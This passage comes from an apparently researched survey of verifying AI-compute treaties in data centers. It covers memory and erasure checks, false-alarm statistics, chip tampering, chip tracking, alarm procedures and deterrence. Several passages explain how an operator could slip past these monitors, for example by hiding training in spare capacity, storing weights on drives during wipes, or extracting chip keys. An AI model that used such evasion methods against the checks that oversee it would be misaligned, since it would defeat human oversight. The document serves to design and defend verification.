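Chip-hours can also mislead when a chip is busy but not fully used. Suppose a chip generates 1,000 tokens a second with a model that uses 50 billion weights per token. It performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, or a tenth of an H100's peak, because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A register would show the chip as occupied for the whole hour, although 90 percent of its arithmetic capacity is unused.

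MIRI's overview therefore proposes resource accounting, which covers arithmetic, memory space and memory speed separately. A simulation would work out how much of each the declared work needed and compare the results with the number of tokens the chips produced. A hidden training job needs some of all three, so it would have to fit into what the declared work left free. If the serving software already runs the memory at full speed, for instance, any training would slow down the replies. But the overview gives no results for the method and refers to work by others that is not yet published.

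Kimpson's current probe can help with the capacity that accounting leaves unexplained, because it checks for undeclared work directly and doesn't depend on an estimate of the chip's maximum speed. The company could also shrink the unexplained share by switching off chips it doesn't need and letting inspectors seal them.

### Checking what is in memory

A hidden training job has to keep its weights, gradients and running averages somewhere. If the company can account for everything in a chip's memory, there is no room left for them.

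Hashing the weights leaves about 30 gigabytes of memory unchecked on each of the eight H100s that share the company's model, and most of that should contain stored results from users' conversations. To check these results, a chip could take a snapshot of its entire memory at a random moment, and the company would later have to account for the snapshot's contents in the sealed environment. Re-running the declared conversations should reproduce the stored results. Any data the company can't trace to declared work would need investigating.

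Truly free memory is easier to check. The verifier can use Monfared and colleagues' test, in which it fills the memory with random data and asks for pieces back. If the company deletes 1 percent of the data to make room for something else, a request for one randomly chosen piece has a 1 percent chance of exposing the deletion, and 459 such requests have a 99 percent chance. The company can't compress the data instead, because random data have no patterns to exploit.

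The company could keep the data on another machine, though, so the verifier again has to time the answers. According to MIRI's overview, a server can read its own main memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and even a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3,000. The network equipment between the verifier's probe and the server also adds delays, but the overview estimates that these vary by only tens to hundreds of nanoseconds if engineers set up the connection carefully. As far as the overview's author knows, nobody has yet demonstrated a network probe that can tell one server's memory from another's.

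### Proofs of secure erasure

The verifier can also require the company to wipe its machines from time to time and prove it. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends a device as much random data as its memory can hold, followed by a nonce. The device must return a hash of the nonce and the data together. Because it can't calculate this hash before it receives the nonce, it can answer correctly only if it has kept all the random data. A correct answer therefore shows that the data have overwritten everything except the small program that does the hashing.

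The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and the device can't get help from another machine. Solid-state drives are harder to check because they contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. MIRI's overview leaves open what an operator could do with this spare storage.

Drives also make wiping slow. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on Amodo's work, estimates from first tests on H200 chips that wiping a system with NVIDIA's newer GB200 would take about 24 hours, mainly because writing to the drives takes so long. Wiping everything except the drives would take about 43 minutes. If the company had to wipe its machines every week, full wipes would take up 14 percent of their working time, and wipes that skipped the drives would take up 0.4 percent.

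A company can resume hidden training as soon as a wipe is over, but to keep its progress it must first save the half-trained model somewhere else, and a limit on network traffic makes that slow. A model with 100 billion weights, together with the running averages used to train it, takes up about a terabyte. At 1 megabyte a second, moving that much data out of a group of chips would take more than 11 days, and moving it back would take as long. If the verifier ordered wipes at short notice, the company would lose any training done since it last saved a copy elsewhere.

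This works only if the wipe includes the drives, because a half-trained model could otherwise be stored there until the chips were free again. Servers without drives would avoid the 24-hour wipe and could load the approved model over the network during one of the occasional fast transfers that Scher and Thiergart would allow. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had plugged in a drive or used the same transfer to send out a half-trained model.

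## Errors, tampering and the combination of checks

Researchers have tried most of these checks on only a few chips, while an agreement between two large countries would cover hundreds of thousands. At that scale, even a test with a small error rate can raise more false alarms than anyone could investigate. When a device is silent, the verifier also has to consider whether it is broken or the operator has tampered with it.

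### False alarms from 100,000 chips

Suppose the agreement covers ten data centers like the company's, with 100,000 chips in total, all doing only permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier has a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, so it would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips in every 30-second round. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. If an inspector needed an hour to resolve each of these alarms, 11,400 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times, about 40 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

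A rate calculated from a single alarm is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Kimpson's result runs from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour.

So many false alarms would make the real cases hard to find. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training a model and the classifier flagged 95 of them, the verifier would have to find those 95 among about 3,150 flagged chips.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by watching each chip for longer before acting. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds, and the classifier would wrongly flag an honest chip in about four of them. If it flags disguised training in 40 percent of windows, or 48 an hour, a verifier that investigates only chips with at least 20 flagged windows in an hour would catch nearly all the disguised training. An honest chip would reach 20 by chance less than once in a billion hours, so all 100,000 chips together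 would cause less than one false alarm a year.

This calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which is probably false because some permitted jobs resemble training much more than others. In the worst case, 3,060 chips run a job that the classifier mistakes for training every time, and watching for an hour only makes the verifier more confident in the same false alarms. The verifier could investigate that job once and list it as an exception, but an operator might then disguise training as that job.

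A large training run uses many chips at once, so the verifier can also count flags across a group. In a group of 1,000 honest chips, the classifier flags about 31 per round. If errors on different chips are independent, this count has a standard deviation of about 5 and reaches 60 about once in a million rounds. If 100 of the chips are training and the classifier detects only half of them, the count averages 78 and reaches 60 in more than 99 percent of rounds. Counting flags across a group can therefore reveal a large run even if the classifier is weak, but it wouldn't help detect fine-tuning on a handful of chips.

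Chips in the same group usually run the same software, however, so their errors tend to coincide. For *n* chips with a false-alarm rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the errors of any two chips, the standard deviation of the count is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from about 5 to 18, so an honest group would reach 60 in roughly 5 percent of rounds instead of one in a million.

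Correlated errors also limit what the verifier gains from adding a second test. Suppose a probe on each power cable has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the verifier acts only when the probe and the classifier flag the same chip. If their errors are independent, both tests would wrongly flag about 31 honest chips out of 100,000. But both respond to changes in power use, so a job that misleads one may mislead the other. If the probe also flags a fifth of the chips that the classifier wrongly flagged, that number rises to 612. Measuring network traffic would probably make a better second test, because its errors have different causes.

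Requiring two tests to agree also means missing more violations. If the classifier detects 95 percent of hidden training and the probe detects 90 percent, and their misses are independent, only 85.5 percent of it will trigger both tests.

### Whether the device can be trusted

These calculations are useless if the operator controls what the devices report. An operator with the chips in its own building might open and alter the hardware, or exploit a flaw in the firmware. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could put that chip's valid signature on any report.

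The security record of commercial hardware is mixed, according to Baker and colleagues. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered by researchers in 2024 in the features that it and its competitor AMD use for confidential computing and related protections. Such designs can improve, as they have on phones. In the early and mid-2010s, iPhone owners could often bypass secure boot with publicly known methods, but those methods later worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update.

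AI chips are less well protected than some other products. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products and are very hard to persuade to give up speed for security. A manufacturer can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but not flaws in the circuits or in firmware stored permanently on the chip. If the chips had to be replaced, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

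Since perfect protection is unlikely, Ansari argues that hardware should only have to be tamper-evident. An operator may be able to defeat a device, but inspectors can tell afterwards that it was tampered with. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Tamper evidence requires inspectors to return regularly and examine a random sample of devices, and it gives the operator time to act between visits.

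Inspectors can't see a backdoor that the manufacturer built in. If the rival government is China's and the company uses NVIDIA chips, China has to consider that the US government might order NVIDIA to sign firmware that reports whatever the US wants. The US would have the same concern about chips from Huawei, which has announced its own version of confidential computing. Dong describes similar distrust over tests of AI models. China sees tests based on US companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, and the US is not much reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider can check.

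Baker and colleagues outline how a government might come to trust a foreign chip. The designer would disclose the plans of the security circuits, and experts would search them for backdoors. Laboratories would then take apart randomly chosen chips, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the scans with the plans. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by scanning different layers on separate copies. By the sampling formula used earlier, laboratories would need about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding a backdoor present in 1 percent of chips. This would cost $9 million at the price above. The governments would also have to take away the designer's usual power to approve firmware.

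Firmware takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version might hide its own presence. Laboratories may therefore also have to examine the memory that holds the first piece of firmware. The rest of the software may be easier to check than expected. Some programs that keep virtual machines apart have only tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for a thorough audit, whereas the Linux operating system has millions.

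A dishonest designer could also understate a chip's speed. The verifier would then underestimate how much work the chips could do, and compute accounting would miss the hidden capacity.

### Secure chips or simple devices under guard

Researchers disagree about whether to solve these problems or avoid them. Those who favor using secure chips point out that only the chip has direct access to the code and data it is processing. An external device has to infer what the chip is doing from its power use or network traffic, which makes errors unavoidable. Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could eventually have the smallest margins of error. These checks could also need less equipment, since a precise external system might require a sensor or tap for every chip, and NVIDIA shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

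In a working draft describing a complete verification system, Cankaya prefers simple external devices under constant physical guard. Even after an inspection, Cankaya treats every processor as untrustworthy unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Guards and cameras monitor who enters the data center and what they touch. Sensors monitor for unexpected radio or sound signals, and inspectors check the cabling. The taps have fixed functions, so they have no software to attack, and the two sides' devices check each other's results.

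This approach is also faster to deploy. Cankaya wants a system that workers can add to existing servers in weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. For the company's $30,000 chips, 1 percent would be $300 each. Designers of a separate device can also put security first, whereas a company that sells AI chips has to compete on speed.

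Guards have to work for as long as the agreement lasts, and someone could bribe or deceive them. An attacker can also build a copy of the system and practice on it in secret. Taps between servers can't capture the data that chips in the same server exchange, and tapping those faster links would require redesigned hardware. Encryption also limits taps, which are useful only if the traffic is readable or the operator provides the keys later.

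For two rival governments in the next few years, the case for external devices is stronger, because each government can make its own without waiting for new chips or trusting the other's chip industry. Signed reports from existing chips would still be worth collecting, since an operator who falsified them would have to keep them consistent with the external measurements. A regulator checking companies in its own country has less reason to distrust the manufacturer and could rely more on the chips. For domestic use, Ansari suggests adapting the counters that chips already have, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors, like the one in the FlexHEG design, for cases that need more assurance.

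### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose combining these approaches in six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They want each layer to be able to check compliance with the whole agreement, including whether declarations are accurate and whether secret data centers exist.

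A cheating operator will look for the violation that is least likely to be detected. Suppose the verifier has a 95 percent chance of detecting a false statement about which model answered users, a 90 percent chance of detecting hidden work on declared chips, and a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data center. The operator will build the secret data center, so the verifier's chance of catching the cheating is about 20 percent, and would still be if the 95 percent figure rose to 99.

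Several layers covering the same part help only if they don't fail together. Three independent layers that each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation have an 87.5 percent chance of detecting it together. If two of them rely on the same chip's key and the operator has extracted it, only the third still works, and the chance falls to 50 percent. Layers are more independent if they measure different things and use parts made by different companies. Taps and power sensors seem independent in these ways, but in Baker and colleagues' design both need trusted computers to analyze the results, so a flaw in those computers could disable both.

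The layers that depend on people have the least in common with the others. They also strengthen the technical checks, because defeating one usually takes accomplices, with one person to find the flaw and another to open the servers. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of any change to a chip's design.

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If each member of a group that size had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a group of 30, it would be 26 percent. A government could choose loyal people and watch them closely, which would lower both figures. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly meet the verifier in person and see some of their employer's claims, so they can recognize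 false ones. They also expect that AI could reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Chips that nobody has declared

No device in the company's data center can detect a second data center elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the wider task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden existing ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become unmanageable as the computing needed for a violation falls. Small facilities use less power, employ fewer people and look like ordinary buildings.

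The research organization Epoch AI has located the data centers that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole, and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If 1 percent of those 4.5 million chips were in a secret facility and were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 64 days.

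New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that NVIDIA designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of those. Only three companies produce the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a declared data center. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on such tracking.

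Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction. This can detect missing chips even if the operator has divided them among many small sites, which satellites would probably overlook. The method works less well for chips sold before the tracking began. In the same interview, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, says a lot of computing power is probably already untracked, and considers this the hard part of verification.

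For those older chips, the verifier has to combine weaker evidence, such as sales records, building permits, satellite images, intelligence reports and tips from employees. An operator might hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies have the necessary experience, and their employees could report the order. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the verifier would need to do this search only once, when the agreement began.

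### After an alarm

When a hash doesn't match or a probe detects undeclared work, the verifier doesn't know whether the cause is cheating, a bad cable or a mistake in its own software. Cankaya warns that if the two sides habitually excuse alarms as malfunctions, a cheating operator can use the same excuse, but if they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

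Knowing how often innocent faults occur helps a verifier interpret mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found roughly one to 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, or about one to 26 a year across 100,000 chips. A verifier that found hundreds of mismatches in a small sample could therefore rule out ordinary random errors, though a single defective part might still have caused many of the mismatches. Cankaya proposes extensive testing before deployment to identify common false alarms and their causes.

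Both governments also need to agree in advance on what happens next. Suppose a probe reports undeclared work on 40 of the company's chips. With the steps that Baker and colleagues list, the response could go as follows:

1. The rival government asks for an explanation. The company says it was processing a large batch of documents overnight.
2. Inspectors examine those 40 chips more closely, for example by re-running more of their recorded work.
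3. If doubts remain, the sealed environment releases more than a yes-or-no result. The company's own employees examine the records first, and the government's inspectors see them only as a last resort.
4. In an urgent case, the government demands that some or all of the chips be switched off during the investigation.
5. If the evidence stays ambiguous, the other parties may impose a partial penalty, so that an operator can't assemble a serious violation from many doubtful incidents.

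Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 per chip-hour in a cost estimate. At that price, switching off the 40 chips would cost the company about $1,900 a day, and switching off all 10,000 would cost $480,000. A pause would therefore be much easier to accept if a probe identified the suspicious chips than if a meter measured only the whole building.

Even when a violation is proven, it may be unclear whether the company acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the host government to report violations on its territory. If the government should have noticed a violation and didn't report it, that would suggest it was involved.

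### How much detection is enough

The verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya relies on the idea of a covert adversary, which the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced to describe someone who will cheat only if they can stay hidden. Such an operator is deterred if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If an operator would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it stands to gain from a violation, any chance of detection above 10 percent is enough to deter it. A verifier with a 5 percent chance of detecting an ongoing violation each month would have a 46 percent chance of detecting it within a year. Random checks suit this situation well because the verifier has to succeed only once.

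Ambiguous alarms weaken deterrence. If the operator expects to explain away four out of five detections as malfunctions, the 46 percent falls to about 9 percent, and cheating becomes worthwhile again in this example. Deterrence therefore depends partly on an agreed procedure for investigating alarms.

The argument is weakest for short violations with a large payoff. The company could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and a 5 percent monthly chance of detection amounts to only about 0.5 percent over that time. Stored records help because the verifier can sample them later and may still catch the violation, but by then the company has the model. A government that believed a forbidden model would give it a decisive advantage might accept almost any penalty, and one that decided to break the agreement openly would no longer care about detection.

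### Keeping the verifier from spying

The rival government also has a motive to misuse the system, because the data center contains models and code that its own companies would want. A procedure that reveals more after each alarm gives that government a reason to raise alarms. The company also has to consider that a device in its servers could sabotage them.

Arms control offers a model for limiting what inspectors learn. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors X-rayed railway cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. According to Fist, in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, the images showed a missile's diameter, which was enough to recognize a forbidden type, but not the design details the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret.

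The closest equivalent for chips is a one-bit answer, "compliant" or "not compliant". Even if the government could rig every check to reveal something useful, 10,000 checks a day would give it only 1,250 bytes. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 2 million years to leak. But a short description of a valuable training method might fit into 10 kilobytes, which would leak in eight days. Baker and colleagues warn that even answers of a few kilobytes could reveal algorithms or small amounts of data, so the operator has to limit the number of answers as well as their length.

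Keeping a test secret protects it against cheating but makes it harder for the operator to know what the test reveals. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests and keeping others secret. Human inspectors could follow up on odd results, but they would remember what they saw. AI systems, whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards, might do the same work, but it isn't clear when they will be reliable enough.

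The company could inspect a random sample of the government's devices and limit what they transmit. It could also require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch each other, as Cankaya suggests. A neutral organization might worry the company less than a rival government would, but it would take longer to set up and wouldn't have a major power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national office employs citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

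Re-runs also put users' secrets at risk, because the company must store prompts that it might otherwise delete. Keeping them for only a few days would reduce the risk, but it would also give the verifier less time to discover a violation.

### How ready the parts are

| Part | What exists | What rival states would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial use on current chips | Protection from an owner who opens the chip, and a way to check the manufacturer |
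| Re-running replies | Laboratory tests and a pilot on H200 chips | A sealed environment, and tests with many users |
| Telemetry classifier | Tests on recorded runs | Readings that the operator can't falsify, and error rates for busy servers |
| Power probes | Tests on single chips | Tests on large groups of chips |
| Interconnect limits | A software test on two servers | Hardware that the operator can't reprogram |
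| Network taps | Commercial taps used for other purposes | A working gateway, and proof that data can't bypass it |
| On-chip verifier | Designs, and a prototype that measures power | New firmware or new chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long experience in other fields | Access to staff, and protection for those who report |

Most of the technical parts have never faced a determined attacker. Lucid Computing has begun to change this with the H100 racks it operates in a research cluster. Amodo reports that government-funded attackers have authority over the test plan, so Lucid can't choose only the attacks its system would withstand. The results will be more informative than a developer's own tests, although an attack team with a limited budget can't show what a major power's intelligence service could do.

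The field is still small. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop where about 40 people spent several days planning verification for future treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026, a one-day meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was being done on most of the specific problems they listed. They counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. They recommend building pilots and having the best available teams attack them before mass production starts.

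Estimates of the time required depend on the approach. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, checks on data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Cankaya's target of weeks or months is for installing equipment that already works, and excludes development time. Ansari cites other researchers' estimate that new on-chip hardware would take 5.5 to eight years to develop and deploy widely.

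Ansari also argues that checks built into chips depend on a few companies making nearly all the chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the hardware would take to develop and deploy. If China or another country began producing large numbers of advanced chips outside the present supply chain, inspectors would have more factories to monitor, and a new security feature from NVIDIA would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.
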